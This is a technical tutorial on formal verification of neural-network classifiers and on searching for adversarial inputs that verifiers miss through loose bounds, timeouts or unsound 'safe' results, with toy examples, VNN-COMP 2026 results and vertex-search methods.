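# Searching for adversarial inputs that formal verification of neural classifiers misses

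## The classifier, the region and the verifier's answer

Formal verification of neural networks is the attempt to prove statements about what a trained network will do. Usually the statement is that a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, gives the same, correct answer for every input in some region. The region might be all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount at each pixel. A program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier.

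Verifiers for networks of practical interest date from about 2017. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) turned the verification of an image classifier into an exhaustive search for misclassified images. In the main track of the field's yearly competition in 2026, the winning verifier settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems and produced no correct answer on the other 209, about 6% (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

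Someone who still needs an answer can search the region for an input that the classifier gets wrong. This search is called falsification, and it also helps check verifiers, which occasionally certify a region that contains a misclassified input.

### The classifier and its margin

A classifier takes a list of numbers, its features, and computes one score for each class. The class with the highest score is its answer. In between sit layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the layer before by fixed weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. Verification papers mostly study the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is just

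ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Each unit leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Katz and colleagues call these the active and inactive cases. As long as no unit switches between them, every score is a linear function of the features and would be easy to check. Switching makes the problem hard. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so we should expect extremely long running times in the worst case. The obvious method is to try both cases for each of n units, which creates 2^n subproblems, or about 2 × 10^90 for the 300 units in each aircraft network.

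The answer depends only on the margin, which is an input's score for the correct class minus its highest other score. The classifier is right if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative. Definitions differ on ties, where the margin is exactly zero. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, requires the correct score to be strictly higher than the others, while *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) accepts a tie.

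Using the margin reduces a question about many scores to one about a single number. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, build this reduction into the network by appending layers until it has a single output, which must be positive everywhere in the region.

### The box and the adversarial input

The region to check is nearly always a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each feature and allows every combination of values in between. The aircraft networks have only five features, while one image benchmark in the 2026 competition includes boxes in which all 150,528 pixel values may change. A box can be a small cube around one input, but it can also be drawn to enclose several inputs. In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, which concerns sentences put to chatbots, a language model turns each sentence into a vector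 of 30 numbers, and the box is the smallest one that contains the vectors of a sentence and its paraphrases.

An adversarial input, or counterexample, is an input inside the box that the classifier gets wrong. Calling it wrong assumes, as Huang and colleagues state, that the user has picked a region in which all inputs truly belong to the same class. The verifier cannot check this assumption. If the box is too large, a counterexample may be an input that truly belongs to a different class, and in the safeNLP case a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence.

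### A classifier with two features

A toy classifier makes all of this concrete. It has two features, x1 and x2, and two classes, A and B. The box is [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], and A is the correct answer throughout. Four ReLU units do the work:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − 0.35)
- h2 = ReLU(0.35 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x2 + 0.3)
- h4 = ReLU(−x2 − 0.3)

The score of A is h1 + h2 + 0.5·h3 + 0.5·h4, and the score of B is always 0.12. Since ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|, the margin comes to

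m(x1, x2) = |x1 − 0.35| + 0.5·|x2 + 0.3| − 0.12.

At the centre of the box, (0, 0), the margin is 0.35 + 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.38, so the classifier is right. At (0.35, −0.3), all four units output 0, so A scores 0 against B's 0.12 and the margin is −0.12. No input gives a lower margin, because absolute values cannot be negative.

The adversarial inputs are those with |x1 − 0.35| + 0.5·|x2 + 0.3| < 0.12. They form a rhombus around (0.35, −0.3) that stretches from 0.23 to 0.47 in x1 and from −0.54 to −0.06 in x2. Its area is 2 × 0.12 × 0.24 = 0.0576. The box has area 4, so the rhombus takes up 1.44% of it. With only two features, random guessing would find the rhombus quickly, because about one random input in 69 lands inside. The toy example is useful because we know the adversarial region exactly, which is almost never true for a real network.

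### Proof and search

The box is safe if m(x) > 0 for every x in it, and unsafe if m(x) < 0 for at least one. Showing that a box is unsafe is very different from showing that it is safe, because a single point is enough. For the toy box, running the classifier on (0.35, −0.3) shows that it is unsafe. Anyone can repeat this check, and it doesn't matter how the point was found.

There is no such shortcut for proving safety, because a thousand correct answers still leave infinitely many inputs untried. Digital images are finite in number, a fact Huang and colleagues build on, but there are too many to check one by one. If each of the 784 pixels in a small greyscale image may go up or down by one level or stay the same, there are 3^784 possible images, or about 10^374. Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", and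 stress that a verifier has to show that no counterexample can exist, not just that a search found none.

The difference mattered when Gowal and colleagues attacked a small image classifier with projected gradient descent (PGD). This search takes many small steps in the direction that lowers the margin, returning to the box whenever a step leaves it. After 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, the classifier still correctly labelled the worst image PGD had found as an eight. Exhaustive search then found an image in the same box that the classifier labelled as a two.

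Results from the 2026 competition suggest that finding counterexamples can be much easier than proving safety. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately minimal baseline that runs PGD, tries some bounds that take fairly little compute, and gives up if neither gives an answer. It found 1,007 counterexamples, within 15% of the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, just over a quarter of the winner's 1,982. These ratios depend on the choice of problems. The team behind one set of image benchmarks, for instance, had removed the images on which PGD or a basic bound already gave the answer. Still, the gap is large and in the expected direction.

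### What a verifier can answer

A verifier's run can end in four ways, and each community has its own terms for them. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard language for writing queries to verifiers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool that won the competition.

| Answer | What it means | Liu and colleagues | Roy and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
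|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No input in the box has a negative margin | holds | unsatisfiable | verified |
| Unsafe, with a counterexample | This input is in the box and the classifier gets it wrong | violated | satisfiable | falsified |
| Unknown | Neither a proof nor a counterexample | unknown | – | unknown |
| Timed out | The time limit ended the attempt | – | – | inconclusive |

A robustness query in that language describes a counterexample, so an answer of "satisfiable" means that the verifier has found one and the robustness property does not hold.

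A verifier is sound if it never calls a box safe when the box contains an adversarial input, and complete if it would always reach a definite answer given enough time. Soundness alone is not very useful, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Papers do not use these terms uniformly. Bunel and colleagues call a method unsound if it can only disprove false claims of safety, which covers every heuristic search. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) combine a verifier with such searches, which they call sound because the searches run each candidate through the actual network before accepting it. The two uses are compatible, because a search can be right every time it reports a counterexample and still be unable to prove that a box is safe.

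Soundness is also a property of the algorithm on paper, and the software that implements it may not be sound. Davis and colleagues point out that verifiers are complicated programs whose bugs can invalidate their proofs. Roy and colleagues add that many verifiers model the network in real-number arithmetic, although the network itself runs in rounded computer arithmetic. The competition's organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a valid counterexample. This rule is sensible outside competitions too, because an "unsafe" answer without an input can be a mistake. Liu and colleagues note that a method that works with approximations may report a violation where none exists.

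"Unknown" and "timed out" call for different responses. If an incomplete verifier finishes and answers "unknown", running it for longer won't change the answer. After a timeout, more time might have settled the question. A tool's label alone may not show the user which of the two happened. The winning verifier, for example, reports an inconclusive result when its time budget runs out.

### Interval bound propagation on the toy

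To cover infinitely many inputs at once, most current verifiers use bound propagation: they compute limits on the network's outputs, layer by layer, from the limits on its inputs. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, keeps one interval per unit and nothing else. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks it as the fastest and loosest of the main methods. Gowal and colleagues give the two rules it needs:

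- For a linear step with weights W and constants b, write the incoming intervals as centres μ and radii r. The new centres are Wμ + b and the new radii are |W|r, where |W| is W with the minus signs removed.
- For a ReLU, apply it to both ends of the interval. This works because ReLU never decreases.

In this form, the whole calculation takes only about as much compute as running the network twice. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) puts the figure at only four runs for a version that handles positive and negative weights separately.

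On the toy box both features have centre 0 and radius 1. The first rule gives the middle column below, and the second gives the last:

| Unit | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | [−1.35, 0.65] | [0, 0.65] |
| h2 | [−0.65, 1.35] | [0, 1.35] |
| h3 | [−0.7, 1.3] | [0, 1.3] |
| h4 | [−1.3, 0.7] | [0, 0.7] |

Adding the lower ends with their weights gives 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 − 0.12 = −0.12. The upper ends give 0.65 + 1.35 + 0.65 + 0.35 − 0.12 = 2.88. So the margin lies between −0.12 and 2.88 for every input in the box. A lower bound above 0 would have proved safety, but with a lower bound of −0.12 the verifier can't prove the box safe or unsafe.

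The verifier has not found a bad input either. It calculates −0.12 as a lower bound on the margin, but doesn't record which input, if any, reaches that bound. The margin at (0.35, −0.3) is exactly −0.12, so the bound is as tight as possible, and the verifier still answers "unknown".

A second toy example, from Bunel and colleagues, shows that a negative lower bound does not prove a box unsafe. Their network computes y = −ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2) on the box [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], and the verifier must prove that y > −5. Interval bound propagation puts each ReLU between 0 and 4, which gives y a lower bound of −8. Reaching that bound would require x1 + x2 to be 4 and −4 at once. The true minimum is −4, so the claim holds. The margin, y + 5, has a lower bound of −3, which is further below zero than the first example's −0.12, even though this box is safe and the first is not.

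Only a concrete adversarial input can prove that the box is unsafe. The heuristic search for one first checks the vertices of the box, where every feature is at one of its limits, and then follows the gradient along the features that change the margin most. If neither step finds an adversarial input, the search splits the box into smaller and smaller sub-boxes and searches each one.

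## Finding out why the verifier missed an input

A verifier can miss an adversarial input for three reasons. Its bounds may be too loose to decide, it may run out of time, or it may wrongly report that the box is safe. The reason determines how much of the verifier's work a search can reuse. After an "unknown", the user has little more than a pessimistic bound. After a timeout, the verifier may already have proved parts of the box safe, and a search can skip those. After a wrong "safe", the adversarial input lies in a part that the verifier ruled out, so the search can't skip anything.

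### Loose bounds

A network with a single input shows how far off a bound can be on a safe box. Let the margin be

m(x) = ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1.5

on the box [−1, 1]. Neither x + 1 nor 1 − x is ever negative there, so both units pass their sums on unchanged. The margin is therefore (x + 1) + (1 − x) − 1.5 = 0.5 for every x. Interval bound propagation puts each unit between 0 and 2. Adding the lower ends gives 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, and the verifier answers "unknown".

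As in the example from Bunel and colleagues, the bound combines values that cannot occur together, because the first unit outputs 0 only at x = −1 and the second only at x = 1. Linear bound propagation, the basis of alpha-beta-CROWN, keeps each unit's value as an expression in x, so the two x terms cancel and its bound is exactly 0.5.

Shrinking the box also helps, because the interval bound for this network is 0.5 − w on a sub-box of width w. Halving the box once raises the bound from −1.5 to −0.5, a second halving raises it to 0, and a third raises it to 0.25, so eight sub-boxes are enough to prove safety. For the two-feature classifier from the previous section, however, any sub-box that contains the adversarial input (0.35, −0.3) has a lower bound of −0.12 or less, no matter how small it is.

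*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) builds larger networks around the same weakness. In one design, the units come in pairs whose inputs always add up to the same positive number, so at least one unit in each pair is always active. The correct class's score is the larger output of the pair, or the smallest of these larger outputs if there is more than one pair. Every other class scores 0. The classifier is therefore right everywhere, but a verifier that bounds the two units separately has to allow for both outputs being 0 at once.

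On 14 boxes of this kind, with a limit of 600 seconds each, the verifier PyRAT proved all 14 safe in 21 seconds on average. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2. A failure to prove safety can therefore be due to the verifier as much as the box, so it makes sense to try a second verifier before any long search.

Another of their designs makes the margin concave, so its lowest value over the box is always at a vertex. Anyone who knows this can check whether a box is safe by evaluating only its vertices. Among the general-purpose verifiers, however, alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT each proved only 19 of the 22 boxes safe, and Marabou proved only 12.

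The clearest sign of loose bounds is a tool that stops before its time limit and answers "unknown". A second sign is a lower bound far below any margin that sampling turns up. Troxell and colleagues measure this distance with the ratio

G = (M − L) / |M|,

where M is the smallest margin among sampled inputs and L is the interval bound. (They add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it is never zero.) The one-input example has G = (0.5 + 1.5) / 0.5 = 4. In a set of 90 queries about classifiers of handwritten digits, 16 had a G of at least 200,000, and Troxell and colleagues suspect that extreme looseness was the main obstacle there. G also grows when M is close to zero, however, so it is worth looking at M on its own. A tiny positive M may mean that an adversarial input is nearby.

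A loose bound is weak evidence in either direction, so the search can follow its usual order and leave splitting for last. Splitting gives the search smaller regions and tightens the bounds, so that some of the sub-boxes are proved safe and can be excluded.

### Running out of time

A complete verifier handles loose bounds by splitting the query into parts until it can decide each one. The number of parts can become very large, and the NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues suggests that no method will avoid this in every case. A fast method for an NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

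Verification is NP-hard because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard logic puzzle. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause hold. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode random formulas in this way. As Ladner and colleagues describe them, each has one input per variable, and one hidden unit per clause plus two per variable. The following encoding uses the same number of units and puts everything into one margin:

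- Each variable becomes a feature between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
- Each clause becomes a unit that outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. For "a or b or not c" the unit is ReLU(c − a − b).
- Each feature t contributes ReLU(t) − ReLU(2t − 1). This is the distance from t to the nearer of 0 and 1, so it penalises values in between.
- The margin is the sum of all these terms minus 0.5.

If some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula, every term is 0 at that input and the margin is −0.5, so the input is adversarial.

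Now suppose no choice works. Take any input in the box and round each feature to the nearer of 0 and 1. Some clause fails at the rounded point, so its unit outputs 1 there. Moving back to the original input lowers that output by at most the total distance moved, and the penalty terms add exactly that distance. The terms therefore sum to at least 1, and the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere. The box is safe exactly when the formula has no solution, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve 3-SAT fast.

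This describes the worst case and predicts little about any particular network. Four tools in the competition solved all 100 of the 3-SAT networks, which had up to 100 variables, with time limits averaging about 100 seconds per query.

Realistic image classifiers can be harder. For the same competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University tested six networks trained with the certified training method from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*. Certified training aims to produce networks that verifiers can prove safe on as many boxes as possible. Kaulen ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network and stopped each query after 1,000 seconds. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are standard collections of small photographs, and a change of 2/255 means each pixel value may move by two of its 255 steps.

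| Images and allowed change | Network | Classified correctly | Proved safe | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 (6.58%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 (14.33%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 (1.34%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 (1.32%) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 (2.36%) |
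| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 (4.01%) |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out, or 4.99%. Together they used up almost 35 days of computing without an answer.

The wide CIFAR-10 network in the second row classifies 85.37% of the images correctly, and the verifier proved 60.28% safe, a gap of about 25 points. If the timeouts all fall on correctly classified images, as they should, they account for more than half of that gap, and the true share of safe boxes could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. The gap is almost as large for the two networks with an allowed change of 8/255, but timeouts explain only about 6% of it.

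Kaulen then chose ten queries per network for the competition, including three per network that had timed out. On this small set of 60 queries, alpha-beta-CROWN, the best verifier, settled 38, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple, the PGD baseline, is a plain gradient search that proved nothing but also found 11 counterexamples. If any adversarial inputs remain in the boxes of the 22 unsettled queries, such a search will probably not find them.

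A timeout does not suggest that a box is unsafe. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* describes ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen that makes networks harder to verify without changing what they compute. It replaces stable units, which never switch between active and inactive inside the box, with units that do. For example, if z always lies between 1 and 3, then ReLU(z) equals z, which also equals 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z). The longer expression has two units that both switch, so a verifier has more cases to consider.

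Where to search after a timeout depends on how the verifier divided the query. Some verifiers split the box into sub-boxes, and the undecided ones are the obvious place to search. Others split on whether a unit is active or inactive. The resulting parts are generally not boxes, so it is simpler to search the whole box again.

The number of features that matter is also a guide. Troxell and colleagues estimate it from the gradient of the margin, which gives the margin's rate of change g1, g2, … along each feature:

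d = (|g1| + |g2| + …)² / (g1² + g2² + …).

They average this over sampled inputs. d is 1 if only one feature matters and r if r features matter equally. In the two-feature classifier, the rates are always ±1 and ±0.5, so d = 1.5² / 1.25 = 1.8.

Splitting along a few features may isolate an adversarial input quickly when d is small. When d is large, there are too many directions to split, so gradient steps that move many features at once are more likely to work. In one set of 30 image queries, seven had a d above 1,000, and at most two of five verifiers could prove any one of them safe. Troxell and colleagues don't claim that such measures fully explain running times, and they ran only a limited number of repeats. Even so, d is a reasonable guide to which search to try.

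### A wrong "safe"

Users can see when loose bounds or a timeout have kept the verifier from reaching an answer. But a wrong "safe" result looks the same as a correct one, so they usually learn of the error only when someone finds a counterexample.

Competitions can miss such errors. In 2023, Marabou certified every query in a set about vision transformers, a type of image classifier, and no entrant had a counterexample to any query. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

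Something similar may have happened in 2026. An entrant called ACT, which came tenth, certified all 200 vision transformer queries, while the overall winner certified 123. All 200 results count as correct because nobody has a counterexample, and they may well be correct. But the benchmark's designers had filtered the queries with PGD, which left few unsafe boxes, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers.

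To make up for the lack of known answers, Zhou and colleagues trained networks to contain errors in places they chose. They started from random inputs with random labels and drew a box around each input. In half of the boxes, they picked a point to become the adversarial input by moving every feature by 98% to 100% of the allowed change. They planted no error in the other boxes, so that developers could not assume that every box was unsafe.

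Training then pursued two aims that pull against each other:

- At the planted point, it pushed the margin down to about −0.01. The team had found that a larger error is easier for attacks to find.
- Elsewhere in the boxes, it used PGD to look for other errors and trained the network to correct them. Fixing one error often brought back an older one, so each round also included the points that PGD had found over the previous 300 rounds.

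The team then attacked each box with 1,000 PGD runs of 5,000 steps each and with AutoAttack, a package of several attacks. They discarded a planted input if any of these attacks on its box succeeded. This left 206 of the 260 planted inputs, across 26 small networks with 10 to 75 features.

With 100 seconds per query, the verifiers gave these wrong answers:

| Verifier | Wrongly certified | Unsafe boxes tested |
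|---|---|---|
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting on units | 10 | 206 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting the box | 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | 10 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the box | 4 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |

The last two tools do not support vision transformers, which account for the other 20 boxes.

The errors of alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT had a single cause, a bug in auto_LiRPA, the software library both tools use to compute bounds. The bug was in the code for average pooling, a layer that replaces each small patch of an image with its average. The code was written for patches that do not overlap, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, although its developers suspect the link to an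 external solver.

Two verifiers that share a library can therefore agree and both be wrong, so a second verifier is a much more useful check if its code is unrelated to the first's. It also helps to check the network's components, because all the wrong answers involved average pooling, vision transformers or tanh. Of the 26 networks, 16 are plain ReLU networks without pooling, and no verifier wrongly certified a box for any of them. The networks are artificial, so these counts show that such bugs exist but are little evidence of how common they are in practice.

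The 2026 competition used 60 queries of this type. Its organisers penalised NeuralSAT for eight answers and alpha-beta-CROWN for one, but the published totals do not separate a wrong "safe" from an invalid or missing counterexample. Invalid counterexamples can add many penalties. Another entrant, Agate, received 955 penalties across the main track, partly because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it wrote.

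Troxell and colleagues tested the opposite error with VeriStress-GT, a method for generating networks and boxes that are safe by construction. Besides the paired units and concave margins, it includes networks whose layers shrink every change to the input, and networks that map the whole box to a single point before any complicated layers begin. Since all 225 boxes are safe, any answer of "unsafe" is a mistake:

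| Verifier | Safe (right) | Unsafe (wrong) | No answer | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

For 22 of the boxes, all from networks built from polynomials, the evidence of safety is weaker than a proof. The team searched them numerically from 50 starting points and found no place where the margin reached zero.

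Many of the eight wrong answers came from numerical tolerances, the small errors that a program allows. For some networks, the team calculated the exact size at which the box first touches an adversarial input. When they set the box to 99.9% of that size, several verifiers wrongly reported it as unsafe.

These 225 boxes cannot expose a wrong "safe", because "safe" is always the right answer. To test for wrong "safe" answers, the team made boxes slightly larger than the exact size, so that each contained an adversarial input. They found a bug in a widely used verifier, which they do not name. An adversarial input may be classified as any of the wrong classes, so the verifier ran several checks in turn. One of its routines appeared to report only the result of the last check. If an earlier check had found an adversarial input and the last had not, the verifier returned "safe". The developers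 have corrected this as well.

Rounding can also make a correctly certified network behave differently once deployed, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World*.

If the verifier may have wrongly returned "safe", the search should cover the whole box and use none of that verifier's code. A splitting search normally saves time by dropping sub-boxes that the bounds prove safe, so a bug in the bounds could make it drop the sub-box that contains the adversarial input. The search should therefore use bounds from an unrelated tool or do without them.

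Gradient search alone may not be enough, since millions of PGD steps per box had failed to find the planted inputs. In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple found no counterexamples in the SoundnessBench queries, while alpha-beta-CROWN found 45. Splitting the box seems to help on some networks. In the original tests on two sigmoid networks, alpha-beta-CROWN found 4 of the 11 planted inputs when it split the box and none when it split on units.

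Checking only the vertices could easily fail, even though every planted input lies close to one. In the network that produced most of alpha-beta-CROWN's wrong answers, a planted input can be up to 0.01 away from the nearest vertex in each feature. On average, changing each feature of a planted input by at most about 0.00026 was enough to reach an input that the network classifies correctly. The network may well classify the vertex correctly too, so a search should also try small steps inward from it.

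## Checking the vertices of the region

Searches often start with the vertices of the box. Testing a vertex takes one run of the classifier, and for some classifiers the lowest margin in the box is always at a vertex.

### When the lowest margin is at a vertex

The simplest case is a linear margin,

m(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wd·xd + b,

where d is the number of features. Each feature adds its own term, so the search can choose each value separately. The sign rule is to put a feature at its lower limit if its weight is positive and at its upper limit if its weight is negative. For m = 0.5 + x1 − 2·x2 on the box [0, 1] × [0, 1], this gives (0, 1), where the margin is −1.5, and no input in the box has a lower one. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) states the general result: for a linear classifier, an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the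 number of features finds an adversarial input in the box whenever one exists.

The lowest margin is also at a vertex under two weaker conditions:

- **The margin is monotone in each feature**, meaning that it never changes direction as one feature moves and the others stay fixed. Start from any input and move one feature at a time to whichever limit gives the lower margin. No move raises the margin, and after d moves every feature is at a limit.
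- **The margin is concave**, meaning that its value at an average of several inputs is at least the average of its values at those inputs. Every input in a box is a weighted average of the vertices. Its margin is therefore at least a weighted average of the vertices' margins, which cannot be below the smallest of them.

These conditions don't always determine which vertex to test. For example, the margin x1·x2 is monotone in each feature, but whether it rises or falls as one feature increases depends on the sign of the other. On [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], its lowest value is −1, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the direction of change is fixed for every feature, testing one vertex is enough.

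In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) build test networks with known answers by fixing the direction in which each feature can move the outputs. Their largest Hopfield networks, which repair lists of signs, have 64 features, of which 31 may vary between −1 and 1, so the region has 2^31 vertices, about 2.1 billion. Since raising a feature never lowers an output, the outputs are lowest when all 31 are −1 and highest when all are 1.

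The argument assumes exact arithmetic. Some of these networks use the SoftSign activation function, which is mathematically monotone but not quite monotone in 32-bit arithmetic. Manino and colleagues show that raising its input from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers its output from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994.

The argument works for a ReLU network if no unit switches on or off inside the box. Every score is then linear, and so is the correct class's lead over each wrong class. The margin is the smallest of these leads, so it is concave. With ten classes, applying the sign rule to each of the nine leads gives at most nine vertices, and one of them has the lowest margin in the box.

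In most boxes that need a search, some units switch, so testing vertices is only a heuristic. It should work better in small boxes, where fewer units switch.

### Evidence that adversarial inputs lie at vertices

Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, ran PGD on CIFAR-10 photographs until it converged, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They report that the solutions were mostly at vertices, and that results were similar on ImageNet, which has larger photographs. They plot the distribution of the changes but give no percentage, so it is unclear how many images ended exactly at a vertex.

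PGD itself may cause part of this pattern. In its usual form, PGD moves every feature by a full step and stops it at the limit of the box. A feature whose gradient keeps the same sign will therefore reach a limit if the search runs long enough, even if an adversarial input lies closer to the centre.

A second experiment is more convincing. On 100 random images, Moon and colleagues compared PGD with a search restricted to vertices. Both methods try to raise the loss, a measure of the classifier's error, and the vertex search reached a slightly higher loss. So for these images, some vertices were at least as bad for the classifier as anything PGD found.

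Later work often starts from this observation. *RayS* (2020), for example, cites Moon and colleagues to justify searching only in the directions of vertices. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, also consider only vertices, on the grounds that strong attacks nearly always use the whole allowed change. That fact is weaker than it may seem, because an image uses the whole allowed change as soon as one pixel reaches its limit, whereas a vertex requires every pixel to reach its limit.

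### How many vertices there are

Each feature that can vary doubles the number of vertices, so a box with d such features has 2^d:

| Network or image type | Features | Vertices |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft networks (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 32 |
| safeNLP sentences | 30 | about 1.07 billion |
| Small greyscale images | 784 | about 10^236 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 3,072 | about 6 × 10^924 |

It makes sense to test all 32 vertices for the aircraft networks, since doing so for all 186 aircraft queries in the 2026 competition would take only about 6,000 runs of very small networks. Testing every vertex for a single safeNLP query would take about a billion runs, which may be possible, but not within the competition's 20-second limit. For images, testing every vertex is infeasible.

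Only features with different lower and upper limits count towards d. Ladner and colleagues note that some of the competition's queries about a large image classifier let just one pixel value vary. The box for such a query has two vertices, even though the network has 150,528 inputs.

### Flipping one feature at a time

When there are too many vertices to test, a local search can start at one and move to better ones. Moon and colleagues start with every feature at its lower limit. They then repeat two stages:

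1. Among the features at their lower limit, find the one whose move to the upper limit raises the loss most. Move it, and continue until no such move helps.
2. Do the same in the other direction, returning features to their lower limit wherever that raises the loss.

If the search runs until neither stage helps, it ends at a local optimum, a vertex that no single flip improves. The method also tests the opposite vertex, where every feature is at its other limit, and keeps the better of the two.

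The search stores how much each flip helped when last tested and retests the most promising flips first, because testing every possible flip before each move would take far too many runs. It also starts by flipping whole square blocks of pixels, 4 by 4 on CIFAR-10 and 32 by 32 on ImageNet. Later rounds divide each block into four. Most successful searches finish before the blocks get very small.

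The remembered values are reliable only if a flip helps less as more features are flipped. Moon and colleagues give a two-feature example where this fails, because the first flip raises the loss by 0.57 and the second raises it by 1.43. The classifier in their example is linear, so both flips lower its margin by the same amount. The loss increases differ because the loss function is curved, and a search that ranks flips by the margin would avoid the problem in this case.

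The local search found adversarial inputs for 48.0% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that the network had classified correctly, compared with 47.2% for PGD with 20 steps. It was limited to 20,000 runs per image and averaged 1,261. That is far more than PGD needs, but the search uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

On ImageNet, the vertex search fell further behind PGD as the box shrank. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and an allowed change of 0.05, the vertex search succeeded on 98.5% of images and PGD on 99.9%. At 0.01, the rates were 81.3% and 99.5%. The vertex search was limited to 10,000 runs per image and had nearly 200,000 values to choose, so its failures don't show that the remaining adversarial inputs were away from the vertices.

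Other methods flip blocks in a fixed order. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) flips the whole list of features, then each half, then each quarter, and so on down to single features, which takes about 2d flips in total. Like RayS, it needs only the classifier's predicted label, not its scores, which is useful for testing a deployed system. Someone checking a verifier's answer normally has the whole network and can choose a better starting vertex, for example by applying the sign rule to the gradient at the centre of the box.

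### Varying only a few features

A search can also fix most features at the limits that the sign rule suggests and test every combination of limits for the rest. Ten free features give 1,024 vertices, and 20 give about a million. The free features should be the most influential ones, which the search can choose by ranking features by gradient.

A calculation by Olivier and Raj shows that the choice of features matters a great deal. To measure how many adversarial inputs surround an image, they picked a random vertex, freed m randomly chosen features, and ran PGD on those features alone. They repeated this for different values of m to find the smallest number of free features that let PGD succeed.

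If N adversarial vertices are scattered at random among the 2^d, the number of free features needed is roughly

d − log2(N).

If d is 30 and one vertex in 1,000 is adversarial, N is about 2^20, so the search needs to free about 10 features and check 1,024 vertices. Guessing vertices at random would take about 1,000 attempts. Freeing random features therefore gains nothing, and any advantage has to come from choosing features that matter more than others.

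### Using the verifier's own bound

A failed proof can suggest a vertex at almost no extra cost. Linear bound propagation gives a linear function that is never above the true margin:

m(x) ≥ w1·x1 + … + wd·xd + b.

If the lowest value of this function over the box is positive, the box is safe. Otherwise, the sign rule gives the vertex where the function is lowest. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, build this step into alpha-beta-CROWN and call the result DRG-BaB. DRG-BaB runs the real network on that vertex. If the network misclassifies the vertex, the box is unsafe and the search ends.

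A bug in the verifier's bounds may therefore lead to an unhelpful vertex, but not to a false counterexample.

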